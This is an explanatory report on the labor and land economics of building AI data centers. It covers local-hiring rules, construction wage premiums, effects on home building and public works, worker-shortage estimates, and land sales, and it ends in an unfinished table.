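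**Prevailing-wage rules** require contractors to pay at least the rate that a government agency finds is usual for each trade in the area. They stop an outside firm from winning work by paying its crew less than local firms do, but they do not require anyone to hire residents. Federal law has applied such a rule to federal construction since 1931, but a privately financed data center is generally exempt unless a state or city attaches the rule to a permit or tax break.

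Hiring conditions can do the most to reserve work for residents, because they can set a minimum share of resident workers. In *Provide High-Quality, Stable, and Local Jobs*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues for binding conditions, including project labor agreements that commit builders to local union workers, yearly workforce reports, and penalties for companies that break their promises. It would rather put these conditions in a general labor law, then in building permits, and only after that in tax breaks, partly because it thinks governments should repeal the tax breaks. A condition on a tax break also applies only to companies that take it.

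Since 2015, Nevada has offered data centers a 75% cut in the tax on business equipment for 10 or 20 years and a 2% sales-tax rate. In return, *Nevada Revised Statutes 360.754* requires at least half of the employees who build the data center to be Nevada residents. The director of the state's economic development office can waive the rule if a company proves that too few qualified residents are available.

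The rule has several weaknesses:

- It counts state residents. A worker from Las Vegas, more than 400 miles from Reno, counts toward a Reno project, while one from Truckee, California, about 30 miles away, does not.
- It counts employees rather than hours or pay. If 50 residents work three months each and 50 travelers work twelve, the project is at exactly 50%, but residents did only 20% of the work.
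- State auditors check at the five-year and ten-year marks, when the crews for the first buildings have usually left.
- The public cannot see the result. The state's reports leave out the resident share, and a company that meets the conditions can decide whether the public sees its audit, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevadans get few details into data centers receiving tax breaks*. Legal experts told the newspaper that this appears to violate state law.

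The Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development (2026) also runs a larger tax break for billion-dollar projects, with the same 50% rule for construction workers but better checks. Companies that take it must provide an outside audit at least once a year and progress reports every quarter for the first two years, while many of the builders are still on site.

Supporters of these rules argue that the public already subsidizes the projects. Nevada approved data-center tax breaks projected to total $457 million in return for a promise of about 300 permanent jobs, so most of the work it could secure for residents is in construction. Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, questions the tax breaks themselves, asking why Nevada should subsidize construction jobs that go to people from other states.

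Opponents of these rules object mainly to cost, delay and a lack of local workers. Builders' associations such as ABC argue that project labor agreements discourage non-union bidders and raise prices. On an AI campus, the increase would be small relative to the total cost. In the low estimate for a 1 GW site, labor costs $1.85 billion. If the rules raised that by 10%, the owner would pay $185 million more, which is 1.7% of the building cost and 0.5% of the $38 billion total including computers.

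Delay is a more serious objection. If the owner has already bought $26 billion of computing hardware and expects it to last five years, each idle day wastes about $14 million, so two weeks of delay would cost more than the 10% rise in labor costs. Local-hiring rules could cause such a delay if a contractor had to wait for residents to become available. A project labor agreement could prevent one, because it normally bans strikes and gives the contractor access to union members from other areas.

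The shortage of local workers is hardest to solve in rural counties. A 50% local-hiring rule at Hyperion's peak would require 3,750 residents, more than nine times Richland Parish's estimated construction workforce. The rule might be achievable if it counted residents of the whole state, but many of those workers would still need camps and allowances, and Richland's residents might gain little. Electricians' apprenticeships are too long for training to close the gap quickly, but four-week courses can qualify residents as laborers or fiber technicians while the site is still hiring.

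## Pay in the building trades and the effect on other building work

Contractors that cannot find enough qualified residents usually bring in travelers, offer higher pay, or do both. The higher pay can be a site premium, which is extra pay for working on a data center instead of a similar project elsewhere. Pay can also rise across the whole trade, including for electricians who wire schools and houses.

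Suppose electricians in a county earn $30 an hour and a data center offers $36. The site premium is 20%, and it ends with the job. If other employers then have to pay $33 to keep their crews, pay across the trade has risen 10% and the site premium has shrunk to 9%. The trade-wide raise may outlast the project, especially where a union agreement sets rates for several years. But it also raises the cost of every other construction project in the county, and owners may delay or cancel some of them. The loss of workers or output on those other projects is called displacement.

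### Pay on data-center sites

One of the most quoted estimates of the site premium comes from Skillit, a hiring platform for construction workers. Its chief executive, Fraser Patterson, told Paoli that workers on the platform average $62,000 a year ($29.80 an hour) on ordinary projects and $81,800 ($39.33 an hour) on data centers, which is 32% more.

Overtime does not explain the gap, because Skillit appears to have left it out. Each salary equals the hourly rate times 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week for a year. Actual paychecks could differ by much more. Someone who works 60 hours a week, with time and a half after the first 40, is paid for the equivalent of 70 hours and so earns 75% more than someone who works 40 hours at the same rate. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) cites reports of specialists doubling their wages by moving to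 data centers, which overtime may help explain.

The mix of workers is a more serious problem for Skillit's comparison. The platform covers 40 trades, from heavy-equipment operators to electricians, and data centers employ an unusually large share of electricians. If electricians earned $35 an hour everywhere and everyone else earned $28, average pay would be $29.40 on a site where 20% of the crew were electricians and $30.80 where 40% were. The second site would pay almost 5% more on average, even though each trade earned the same on both. Data centers may also attract more experienced people or be in places where pay is already higher. Paoli writes that "the same workers" earn more on data centers, but this could mean the same individuals or just the same pool of users. Skillit also has a commercial interest in the result, because it needs workers to sign up and contractors to believe that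 hiring is difficult.

Skillit's figure for ordinary projects agrees with federal data. BLS put median annual pay in May 2024 at $62,350 for electricians and $62,970 for plumbers, as quoted in GMT8 Press' *AI data centers are creating a labor market shock in the trades*. Average hourly pay across the whole construction industry was higher, at $38.30 in July 2024, according to the National Association of Home Builders' (NAHB) *Labor Report Shows Dire Need for New Construction Workers* (2024). That average includes managers and office staff, so it is a poor benchmark for craft workers. BLS data cannot confirm the 32%, because they do not show which electricians work on data centers.

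The job site Indeed found an even larger premium in advertisements, with hourly installation jobs at data centers offering 42% more than those elsewhere, or about $10 an hour (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). That implies pay of roughly $34 an hour instead of $24. But the ten largest technology companies placed 71% of the data-center advertisements in 2026, and these companies normally leave construction hiring to contractors. Many of the advertisements are therefore probably for people who maintain finished data centers.

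Union electricians often receive the premium outside their hourly rate. A local IBEW agreement normally sets one minimum rate for inside wiremen throughout its territory, whether they work on a data center or a hospital. Contractors can pay more than the minimum, but they can also compete by guaranteeing overtime or adding bonuses and daily allowances. In *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Ken Simonson, chief economist of the builders' association AGC, said that data-center developers pay for overtime, travel, meals and housing to bring in workers from other parts of the country. He called these costs minor compared with the income developers expect from opening sooner.

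### Pay in places with many data centers

To see whether pay gains spread beyond data-center sites, Gusto, which sells payroll software to small businesses, compared pay across counties. Its report, *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America’s AI Data Center Hotspots*, uses the payrolls of more than 400,000 small and medium-sized firms from December 2023 to December 2025. It defines a hotspot as a county in the top 10% by total data-center power capacity. In seven trades linked to data-center building, median pay was $5,634 a month in hotspots and $5,262 elsewhere, a gap of 7.1%. The gap was 5.8% after adjusting for the cost of living, the mix of occupations and company size.

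Gusto's evidence is better than Skillit's because it comes from payrolls and adjusts for some of the differences between places. But as Chamberlain acknowledges, it cannot show that data centers caused the pay gap. Pay in those counties may have been higher before any data center arrived. Gusto also did not adjust for hours, so some of the gap could be overtime.

Data-center demand alone does not easily explain the pay differences between trades. Plumbers and pipefitters earned 20% more in hotspots, but electricians, who do more of the work on a data center than any other trade, earned 2.5% less. Gusto attributes this to the absence from its records of large union contractors, which often do the electrical work. That would explain why the data do not show the site premium. But if large contractors were competing hard for electricians, small firms nearby would also have to pay more to keep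 theirs, and Gusto's figures show no sign of this.

Welders' pay grew 12 percentage points faster in hotspots than elsewhere over two years but ended only 1.2% higher, so it must have started about 10% lower. That looks more like catching up than a premium. Gusto's hiring figures are even weaker evidence. They show employment in these trades growing 25% to 28% in a year both inside and outside hotspots, while national construction employment was nearly flat. Much of that growth probably reflects which firms use Gusto.

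Payscale, which sells pay data to employers, looked for a national effect on construction pay and found no dramatic one. Its *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* lists the ten construction job titles whose base pay grew fastest over twelve months. Construction planners' pay grew fastest, at 17.6%, and electricians were not on the list. The table shows Payscale's figures beside Gusto's.

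| Trade | Gusto: hotspot pay compared with elsewhere | Payscale: national change in 12 months | Payscale: Dallas pay compared with national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbers | +20% | +5.6% | −10% |
| Heating and cooling mechanics | +4.3% | +3.6% | −7% |
| Welders | +1.2% | +8.3% | −4% |
| Electricians | −2.5% | not in the top ten | not given |

Payscale's job titles have grades, such as Plumber II, so the rows match only approximately. Payscale says pay in Dallas is low probably because of cheaper living costs, plenty of workers and weaker unions, and suggests that low pay is one reason developers like Texas. Data centers may still have raised pay there, but only the change over time could show this. Traveling crews also get much of the extra money as overtime and allowances, which base pay leaves out.

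KPMG found a clearer effect in federal wage data. According to Osmonbekov, pay at nonresidential electrical contractors rose 6.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, against 2.6% at contractors that wire houses. The gap was the widest since at least 2000. In the dozen states where developers are building the most data centers, KPMG found that weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling technicians rose nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, against about 4% for all industries nationwide. This second comparison mixes differences in trade and location. The first is cleaner, though a weak housing market could have widened the gap between contractors by holding down pay for house wiring.

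Data-center demand alone seems too small to explain a gap of four percentage points. Data-center construction spending grew by nearly 30% in the year to December 2025, to an annual rate of $45 billion, according to *Data Center Construction Spending*, from ABC Carolinas, a regional branch of the builders' association ABC. At the rough Abilene ratio of 1,100 job-years per $1 billion, the increase of about $10 billion needed some 11,000 more workers. Perhaps 2,300 to 4,500 of them were electricians, or about 0.3% to 0.6% of the country's 820,000. Later revisions raised the spending figures, but even twice as many additional electricians would be a small share of the trade. More overtime, demand from power projects and weak housing probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

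Construction workers who change jobs have had larger raises than those who stay. Richardson (2026), chief economist of the payroll company ADP, reported that pay for construction workers who switched employers was up 12.9% in the year to June 2026. In all but two months since August 2023, job changers' pay has grown faster in construction than in any other sector. Data centers could be part of the reason, but that lead began when they were a much smaller part of construction. People tend to move because the new job pays more, so job changers' raises overstate what the average worker got.

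At the level of counties, research that Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes found that building data centers left wages unaffected.

### How a project raises pay across a trade

A simple formula explains why a data center could raise pay a lot in one place and hardly at all in another:

pay rise = s ÷ (e + h)

Here s is the number of workers the project needs, as a share of the workers already in the trade in that area. The letter e measures how much the supply of labor grows when pay rises. If e is 2, a 10% rise adds labor equal to 20% of the existing workforce, through travelers, people from other trades, newly trained residents or longer hours from existing workers. The letter h measures how much other employers cut back when pay rises. If h is 1, a 10% rise makes them employ 10% fewer people.

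Pay has to rise until newcomers and workers released by other employers together fill the project's posts. After a pay rise of w, newcomers make up e × w of the workforce and released workers h × w. These must add up to s, so w = s ÷ (e + h). The share of posts filled from other projects is h ÷ (e + h), which does not depend on the project's size.

If an area has 1,000 electricians and a data center needs 300, s is 30%. With e at 2 and h at 1, pay rises 10%. The higher pay attracts 200 new electricians, and other employers employ 100 fewer, so a third of the data center's electricians come from other projects. The project has 300 gross jobs but adds only 200 net jobs to the area.

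The 900 electricians who stay with other employers also gain. If each earned $62,350 before, a 10% raise gives them about $5.6 million more a year in total. Their employers pay for this, not the data center, and eventually pass the cost on to customers such as school districts and home buyers.

| Case | s | e | h | Pay rise | Posts filled from other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 2 | 1 | 10% | 33% |
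| Large metropolitan area | 5% | 2 | 1 | 1.7% | 33% |
| Few newcomers arrive | 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 67% |
| Travelers come readily | 30% | 5 | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| Other owners have to build anyway | 30% | 2 | 0.2 | 14% | 9% |

These values for e and h are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for data centers. Both change over time. For electricians, e is low in the first months, since an apprenticeship takes four or five years, and it rises as travelers hear about the work. The formula works only for fairly small changes, so its answer would mean little at Meta's Hyperion campus, where the peak crew outnumbers the region's construction workers and s is above 100%.

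The formula also assumes that everyone in the trade is paid the same rate, but contractors can in effect pay travelers more by giving them a daily lodging allowance. A contractor that does this and leaves the hourly rate alone can fill the site without pushing up the wages of local electricians. Other builders in the area then keep more of their workers, and resident electricians gain less. This may be part of the reason some studies find large pay premiums on the sites and little effect on local wages.

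### The Trans-Alaska pipeline

The best historical parallel is the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, which was very large for the place where it was built. Contractors built it between 1974 and 1977, and it was then the largest privately financed construction project in history. ISER (1976), a research institute at the University of Alaska, reported that the project directly employed over 22,000 people at its peak, plus support staff. Alaska had about 300,000 residents at the 1970 census, so direct employment alone equaled one in fourteen residents.

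In *The Alaskan Labor Market during the Pipeline Era*, Carrington (1996) used the pipeline project to test several models of how a labor market reacts to a large, temporary and expected rise in demand. Building a data center raises demand in the same way, since employers and workers know roughly when the work will start and finish. Carrington found that Alaskan wages were very flexible and that the supply of labor responded strongly to pay, with existing workers putting in longer hours and more people taking jobs.

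In the formula, e was high, but pay still changed a lot because s was very large. Since wages are flexible, boom pay will probably not last after a project like this finishes.

Alaska had a single giant project and could draw workers from the rest of the United States, whereas data-center developers are now building in many states at once, and an electrician who goes to Louisiana is not available in Texas. A pay rise in any one county may readily attract workers from elsewhere, but the national supply of electricians responds slowly to higher pay. CSIS similarly expects specialized workers to move between regions over time, but warns that a local lack of skilled labor could delay projects and leave equipment idle in the short run.

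### Higher costs for other builders

Building costs rose over 7% in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9% nationally, according to Oxford Economics, which attributes the difference to regional demand from data centers. On a $50 million school, the extra three percentage points would add about $1.5 million.

The connection with data centers is only partly convincing. Dallas is a major data-center hub, and Baltimore is close enough to Northern Virginia to compete for the same crews, but Pittsburgh is much farther from either hub. A chart note in *Data Centre boom raises costs across Construction markets* (Iacobacci, 2026) shows that Oxford Economics took its cost figures from Engineering News-Record (ENR), a trade magazine. ENR's long-running building cost index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of steel, cement, lumber and the skilled labor of bricklayers, carpenters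 and ironworkers. If the figures come from that index, they do not measure the pay of electricians or pipefitters, and steel prices could explain some of the rise. Iacobacci also reports delays in other kinds of construction as labor becomes harder to find, but does not say how many.

The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) reports the results of the contractor survey that the association runs each year with NCCER, which sets training standards for construction. Among firms reporting on the effects of data centers, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers and 49% reported pressure on wages. In addition, 36% said their open positions had become harder to fill, and 30% reported higher turnover.

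The analysis describes these firms in one place as "reporting on those effects" and in another as contractors that do data-center work, who made up 28% of respondents. If the second description is right, the 58% is only about 16% of all the firms surveyed, and the survey mostly recorded the experience of firms that gain from the boom, not of home builders and small contractors who lose crews to it.

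The survey drew too few responses from individual states to give usable state-level results. Georgia overtook Virginia as the busiest state for data-center construction at the end of June 2026, but only about half a dozen Georgia firms answered the survey, according to *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026). A third of them, or roughly two, reported the same pressures.

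Some of AGC's figures suggest that data centers are not the main cause of trouble in other building work. In the 2026 survey, 42% of firms said worker shortages had delayed projects, down from 45% a year earlier, even though data-center spending had risen sharply in between. In six months, 55% had seen at least one project other than a data center canceled, postponed or scaled back. The main reasons they gave were rising costs (34% of firms) and financing that was unavailable or too expensive (27%). Rising costs include wages, but also steel, copper and tariffs.

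The effects also differ by firm size. Overall, 37% of firms had cut their headcount by at least 5% and 34% had increased it by at least 5%. Among firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, 79% had grown. Large contractors win most of the data-center work, so some workers have probably moved to them from smaller firms, either for better pay or because their old employer had run out of projects.

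Turner & Townsend has warned of a similar pattern outside the United States, a "two-speed construction market" in which contractors and suppliers concentrate on high-margin technology projects while housing and commercial developers struggle to find workers (Data Centre Review, *AI data centre boom is straining the global construction workforce*, 2026). About 78% of the markets in its survey reported labor shortages, according to Electrical Review's *Data centre boom deepens UK electrical skills shortage*. Data centers were Britain's second-best-performing construction sector, behind defense, so they are not the only source of competition for electricians there.

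### Home building

Home builders complain most about losing workers to data centers. Richard Osika, a developer and general contractor, told Osmonbekov that when a large data center is hiring nearby, the crews he was counting on get booked or pulled away. The job figures at first seem to support him. Contractors that work on houses lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those that work on data centers, factories and offices gained 80,600.

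If all 27,800 workers had moved to nonresidential work, they would account for about a third of its gain. But the figures would be the same if home building had shrunk for unrelated reasons and its workers had then looked for other work.

If data centers were drawing workers away from home builders who wanted to keep them, those builders would have to raise pay even as employment fell. If demand for houses was falling, pay and employment would both be weak. The second explanation fits better. Pay at residential electrical contractors rose only 2.6% in the year to early 2026, and NAHB reported that wage growth for residential building workers slowed notably in 2025. Home building was already losing workers before the steepest part of the data-center boom, with 26,100 jobs lost in a year, according to the Home Builders Institute's *Construction Labor Market Report Fall 2025* (2025).

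Simonson, the AGC economist, also doubts that data centers explain the housing slump and mainly blames mortgage rates and house prices that are high relative to incomes. Builders started about 1.36 million homes in 2025, compared with more than 1.8 million a year during the 2004–2006 boom, and starts fell another 5.2% in September 2026.

The best evidence from home builders is their own survey, in which an average of 47% reported shortages across nine trades in September 2026, up from 42% in April 2025. In the past, reported shortages have eased when home building slowed. For example, the share of builders short of finish carpenters fell from 85% in 2021 to 65% in February 2024 as building volumes dropped, according to NAHB's *Labor shortages ease but remain worse than in the last boom* (2024). Shortages have now risen while housing is weak, which suggests that something outside housing is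 taking workers.

Data centers are one possible cause of builders' labor shortages, and Paul Emrath, who runs NAHB's surveys, specifically names them. Immigration enforcement is another. Immigrants make up 25.5% of the construction workforce, and 16% of the contractors in AGC's survey said their subcontractors had lost workers because of enforcement. Builders could be short of roofers and framers because of enforcement and short of electricians because of data centers, and an average over nine trades would not separate the two effects.

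KPMG compares the loss of workers from homebuilding to an earlier episode, when immigration enforcement shrank the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013. The affected counties built fewer homes, and the price of new homes of the same quality rose 12% to 17% within three years, but construction wages did not rise. The episode is only a rough guide to the effect of data centers, which draw away mostly electricians and pipefitters and usually not laborers and framers.

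### Schools and public works

There is less evidence about public building, where the effect probably works differently. A school district or water authority often has a fixed sum from a voter-approved bond. If bids come in 7% higher, it cannot easily raise the budget, so it builds less, waits, or drops part of the design. A delayed school may therefore never appear in the statistics as a canceled project.

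Contract terms can also make it harder for public projects to attract contractors. In the tightest markets, such as Northern Virginia, Texas and Arizona, contractors may refuse to bid unless the contract price can rise with the cost of labor and materials, according to ThinkSet, a magazine published by the consulting firm BRG. A data-center developer in a hurry can accept that condition, but many public bodies must ask for a fixed price.

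So far there are few signs that public works contractors as a group are losing their crews. About half of the federal and heavy contractors in AGC's survey, who build roads, dams and similar works, increased their headcount over the year, as did about half of the utility contractors, though some of their work is for data centers. But Construction Dive (2026) reported that in AGC's outlook for 2026, contractors were more optimistic than a year earlier only about data centers and power, and less optimistic about transportation and other public infrastructure. This seems to reflect concern about funding and demand more than about workers.

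### Is the country short of 349,000 workers?

Builders' associations often give the labor shortage as a single number. Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), for example, estimated that the industry would have to attract 349,000 new workers in 2026 to balance labor supply and demand.

Economists use the word "shortage" more narrowly, to mean that employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are willing to take the jobs. Employers normally respond by raising pay, which attracts some workers and leads some employers to manage with fewer. A shortage can last if something holds pay down, or if training takes so long that higher pay cannot bring in workers quickly. As evidence of a shortage, an economist would look for vacancies together with pay that is rising faster than in similar occupations.

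ABC's number is a forecast of how many people would have to join the industry if employers went on building in the same way, not a count of posts that employers have failed to fill. DCD's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* describes how ABC's model works. It starts with an inflation-adjusted forecast of construction spending and adds about 3,450 jobs for each additional $1 billion, then takes account of job openings, unemployment in the industry and expected retirements. Pay does not appear in this description.

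Construction would need many of the 349,000 new workers ABC estimates for 2026 even without data centers. ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, attributes the need mainly to retirements and partly to fast-growing demand from data centers and chip factories in certain regions and occupations, according to NCCER's *Construction Needs 349K New Workers in 2026* (2026). ABC's estimates also fell every year, from 546,000 in 2023 to 501,000 in 2024 and 439,000 in 2025, while data-center construction was growing quickly.

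Construction had about 8.3 million payroll jobs in both July 2024 and fall 2025, and *Construction Jobs Grow in May, Driven by Data Center Boom* (Keating, 2026) reported 8.34 million in May 2026. If the earlier estimate of 439,000 workers needed in 2025 meant net growth, as NCCER's wording suggests, the industry needed to grow by about 5% but barely grew. If the estimate includes replacements for retirees, the industry could have hired all 439,000 without its total changing, and the payroll figures cannot show whether it did. Either way, the figures do not show that 439,000 jobs went unfilled.

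ABC's ratio of 3,450 jobs per $1 billion is also a poor fit for data centers because it comes from construction as a whole, including houses and repair work, which need much more labor per dollar. The Abilene ratio is less than a third as high. Data-center spending rose by roughly $50 billion between October 2025 and October 2026. That increase would mean about 170,000 jobs at ABC's ratio, before any adjustment for inflation, and 55,000 at the Abilene ratio. If data centers supply most of the growth in a spending forecast, ABC's model will overstate how many workers the industry needs.

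Other estimates of the shortage vary because they count different things. CSIS's figure of 140,000 covers only data centers and their power supply, and assumes its fastest scenario for AI growth. Ed Brady, chief executive of the Home Builders Institute, which trains construction workers, put the shortfall at 300,000 skilled workers and said that five people retire for every two who enter, according to Columbia Gorge News. ABC expects the need to grow again, to 456,000 in 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

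By the economists' test, there is good evidence that some trades are short of workers. Among AGC's respondents with openings for electricians, 81% had difficulty filling them, the highest share for any craft. Pay is rising much faster at nonresidential electrical contractors than in house wiring. The evidence for a general shortage of 349,000 construction workers is weaker, since about 481,000 construction workers were unemployed in 2025, according to ThinkSet. Some of them were between jobs, and many had the wrong trade or lived in the wrong place.

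### Workers left free by weak building elsewhere

Unemployed and underused workers change the formula. If a share u of the area's workers is idle and willing to work at the current rate, they can fill some of the posts before pay has to rise:

pay rise = (s − u) ÷ (e + h)

In the example of 1,000 electricians, if 100 are out of work when the data center arrives, pay rises 6.7% instead of 10%, and other projects lose about 67 electricians instead of 100. If 300 were out of work, pay would not rise and other projects would lose no electricians.

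Much of American construction was weak enough in 2025 and 2026 to leave workers available for other projects. Total construction spending fell 1.4% in 2025, and ABC Carolinas calculated that declines in other nonresidential building outweighed data-center growth. Several large chip and battery factories were also nearing completion. In July 2026, nearly every economic report on the industry showed data centers strong and other private projects weak, according to *Data centers dominate construction's latest economic reports* (Obando, 2026).

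Electricians and pipefitters from a chip factory can move to a data center with little retraining, because both kinds of building have dense power and cooling systems. Electricians who wire houses need more preparation, though many have made the change. Brady said former housing workers were going to data centers because the housing market was weak. Iacobacci also lists softer housing among the things that have relieved the pressure for now. Framing carpenters have few of the skills needed to build a concrete and steel data center, so a surplus of framers in Ohio does not help a Texas site that is short of electricians.

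The slack in the building trades would shrink if mortgage rates fell and home building recovered. Builders would then try to hire back electricians and plumbers, far more of whom now work on data centers than during the last housing upturn. Pay across the trades and the cost of new homes would probably both rise faster than they have so far.

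## Land sales, brokers, title insurers and lawyers

A landowner receives a single payment, which can be more than any tradesperson on the site, paid by the hour until the job ends, will earn in a lifetime. In the first quarter of 2026, data-center buyers paid $3.3 billion for 16 US parcels, an average of about $206 million each, according to figures from the broker Avison Young in CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices*. Those purchases made up 30% of all spending on development land, up from 19% a year earlier, although the number of parcels fell from 20 to 16.

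Brokers, title insurers and lawyers earn fees for arranging these sales. The fees are much smaller than the land prices, but they pay people for their work.

### How a buyer puts a site together

A large campus seldom fits on one farm, so a broker or land agent looks for adjoining parcels near a high-voltage line, a substation and water, then approaches the owners. The buyer usually acts through a shell company, a legal entity with no business of its own and a name that does not identify its parent. Meta used one called Laidley LLC in Louisiana. The buyer commonly asks owners, and sometimes county officials, to sign confidentiality agreements.

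Keeping the buyer's identity secret holds down the price of land. Suppose a developer needs ten farms of 60 acres each and offers $60,000 an acre, or $36 million in total. If the tenth owner learns that a trillion-dollar company has already bought the other nine farms, they can ask for several times as much, because the campus may not work without the last one. Options reduce this risk further, since the developer can sign up all ten owners before buying any land.

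If the options cost 2% of the price per year, the developer pays the ten owners a total of $720,000 a year. If the utility refuses to supply power, the developer loses only these payments and what it spent on engineers and lawyers. If the utility agrees, the developer buys at the price set in the option even if the land has doubled in value, so owners who signed early miss most of the gain. Because the deals are confidential, neighbors may not hear of a project until the zoning hearing is announced.

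A land-use lawyer handles the rezoning. In Northern Virginia, home builders may want the same land. David Rubenstein, a real-estate lawyer at Polsinelli, said in GlobeSt's *Data Centers Muscle In on Developers' Turf* (2026) that this competition is largely specific to that region and that most data-center developers prefer sites "well away" from homes. He also stressed the tax revenue and infrastructure that data centers bring, benefits a developer's lawyer would normally present to a county board.

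The buyer also needs title insurance, which covers losses from ownership problems that existed before the sale, such as an unpaid mortgage, a missing heir or someone else's right to run a pipeline across a field. The buyer pays one premium at closing, and the premium rises with the sum insured. Before issuing the policy, the insurer searches the land records. Mark Seaton, chief executive of the title insurer First American, said in LSEG's *Q1 2026 First American Financial Corp Earnings Call* (2026) that a Texas search goes back 15 years, while one in Oregon can go back to the government's original grant of the land. A site assembled from ten farms needs ten searches. Construction lenders normally want their own policies, so the insured sum can grow from the price of the land to several billion dollars.

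The developer usually closes the purchase once it has the zoning and a commitment from the utility. Some firms specialize in the stage before that. CBRE, the world's largest commercial real-estate services company, obtains development rights, makes some improvements to the land and sells the site, according to Bisnow's *CBRE Earnings Jump 34%, Fueled By Data Center Boom, Deal Rebound*.

### Prices per acre

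Northern Virginia is the most established data-center market, and land there is extremely expensive. The prices of the two largest deals below come from public records, as reported in CoStar News' *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges* (2025). Microsoft's price comes from tEDmag's *Data Centers Are Outbidding Home Builders for America's Land*, and Starwood's from CRE Daily's *Data Centers Land Fetches Record Price in Fairfax County*.

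| Buyer and location | Year | Acres | Price | Price per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC Capital Partners, Loudoun County | 2025 | 97 | $615 million | $6.3 million |
| Starwood Capital, Fairfax County (agreed) | 2026 | 42 | $166.8 million | $4.0 million |
| Microsoft, Prince William County | 2024 | 124 | $465.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Amazon, Prince William County | 2025 | about 189 | $700 million | $3.7 million |

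The Real Deal's *Amazon drops historic sum on Virginia data center site* (2025) reported that Amazon bought roughly 70% of a 270-acre site, so its acreage is an estimate.

Buyers in emerging markets pay much less, and prices there are harder to find. GlobeSt's *Some Farmers Are Rejecting Massive Data Center Buyouts* (2026) mentions an offer of $120,000 an acre. That is about a thirtieth of the Prince William County price but roughly twenty times the average value of American cropland, which the US Department of Agriculture put at about $5,800 an acre in 2025. The offer is weak evidence of typical prices, because the owner turned it down and reporters writing about refusals tend to pick the most striking sums.

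More of the spending on land is likely to go to frontier markets. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), about 64% of new capacity is in these markets, which include West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio. CRE Daily reports that Cushman & Wakefield counts $91 billion of frontier-market projects under construction and $631 billion planned or precommitted. Many of the planned projects may never break ground.

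### What a power connection adds

Cushman & Wakefield says land values are "diverging sharply" between sites with and without power. The gap is hard to measure because sale prices reflect zoning and location as well as the power connection.

The Loudoun County site gives an idea of how much all three can add together. *Land In "Data Center Alley" Sets New Price Record* reports that the seller, JK Land Holdings, had bought it for $57 million four years earlier. The price rose from about $590,000 an acre to $6.3 million, an increase of more than 80% a year. Some of that increase came from the general rise in data-center land prices, so not all of it can be credited to power or the seller's own efforts.

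Developers pay so much for sites with power because they can start collecting rent sooner. As a rough example, suppose a 100-acre site can hold a 100 MW data center that rents for $100 per kilowatt a month, or $120 million a year. If a site with power can open two years before one without, it brings in $240 million of rent in that time, before running costs. Paying an extra $1 million an acre for the powered site would cost $100 million. The rent is an assumption, but the premium would still be worth paying if the rent were considerably lower.

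The calculation also explains why a farm beside a substation can be worth many times more than a similar farm ten miles away. The difference depends on whether the substation has spare capacity, and farmers usually don't have that information, although the utility does.

### Homeowners and farmers

In 2024, Stream Data Centers bought a subdivision of 55 homes in Elk Grove Village, Illinois, near Chicago, and knocked it down to build three data centers totaling 2.1 million square feet. It paid nearly $1 million per house, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land*, or almost $55 million in total. Assuming each house would otherwise have sold for $400,000, the owners gained about $33 million, though some of that would have gone on moving costs and higher mortgage rates.

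A developer offered homeowners in Ashburn, Virginia, $4.4 million an acre for a neighborhood of about 150 homes on 130 acres, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*. That would total $572 million, or an average of $3.8 million per home. A deal of this kind can fail if a few owners refuse or the county rejects the rezoning.

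Some owners don't want to sell at any price. Their land is a home and a livelihood as well as an asset. A farmer named Huddleston told the men who came to buy her land, "You don't have enough to buy me out." GlobeSt reported that other farmers had turned down $15 million and $80 million, and that owners sometimes refused even when developers invited them to name their own price.

Farmers who rent their fields cannot decide whether to sell them. If the owner sells, the tenant loses the land and normally receives none of the sale price.

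### Wealth changes hands, but few people go to work

A land sale transfers money from the buyer to the seller and employs almost nobody. JK Land Holdings sold the Loudoun County site for $558 million more than it had paid, which would cover a year's pay for about 5,600 construction workers at $100,000 each.

Gross domestic product, the usual measure of a country's output, excludes the price of land because the land already existed. It includes brokers' commissions and lawyers' fees because they pay for new work. A state that adds land purchases to construction spending when it reports a project's "investment" is therefore adding a transfer of wealth to payment for work.

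The transfer can still lead to work later, depending on what the seller does with the money. Fairfax County plans to use the proceeds of its $166.8 million sale to help fund police training facilities, whose construction will employ building crews. A farmer who clears $10 million after tax and spends 4% of it each year adds $400,000 a year to local businesses' sales, enough to support a few jobs, but the area loses that spending if the farmer retires to another state.

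A third use of the money is to buy other real estate. American tax rules encourage this by letting sellers postpone tax on the gain, generally if they buy within 180 days. Farmers who do this often buy another farm, so the money goes to another landowner and may raise the price of farmland for neighbors who want to expand.

The local share of the gain also depends on who owned the land. *4 Major Data Center Deals Changing NoVA's Landscape* (Williams, 2026) describes Chuck Kuhn, who owns JK Land Holdings, as a local businessman. Stanley Martin, the home builder that sold Amazon its site, is also based in Northern Virginia, though its profits go to its owners, who may live elsewhere. If a distant investment fund bought the land a few years before the data center arrived, most of the gain leaves the county.

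### Land and fees on a 1 GW campus

Vantage's $15 billion complex in Wisconsin covers 672 acres, so 600 acres is a reasonable rough estimate for a campus with 1 GW of computers and a facility cost of $12 billion. At that size, land's share of the cost depends almost entirely on location.

| Price per acre | Cost of 600 acres | Compared with the $12 billion facility cost |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 (refused offer) | $72 million | 0.6% |
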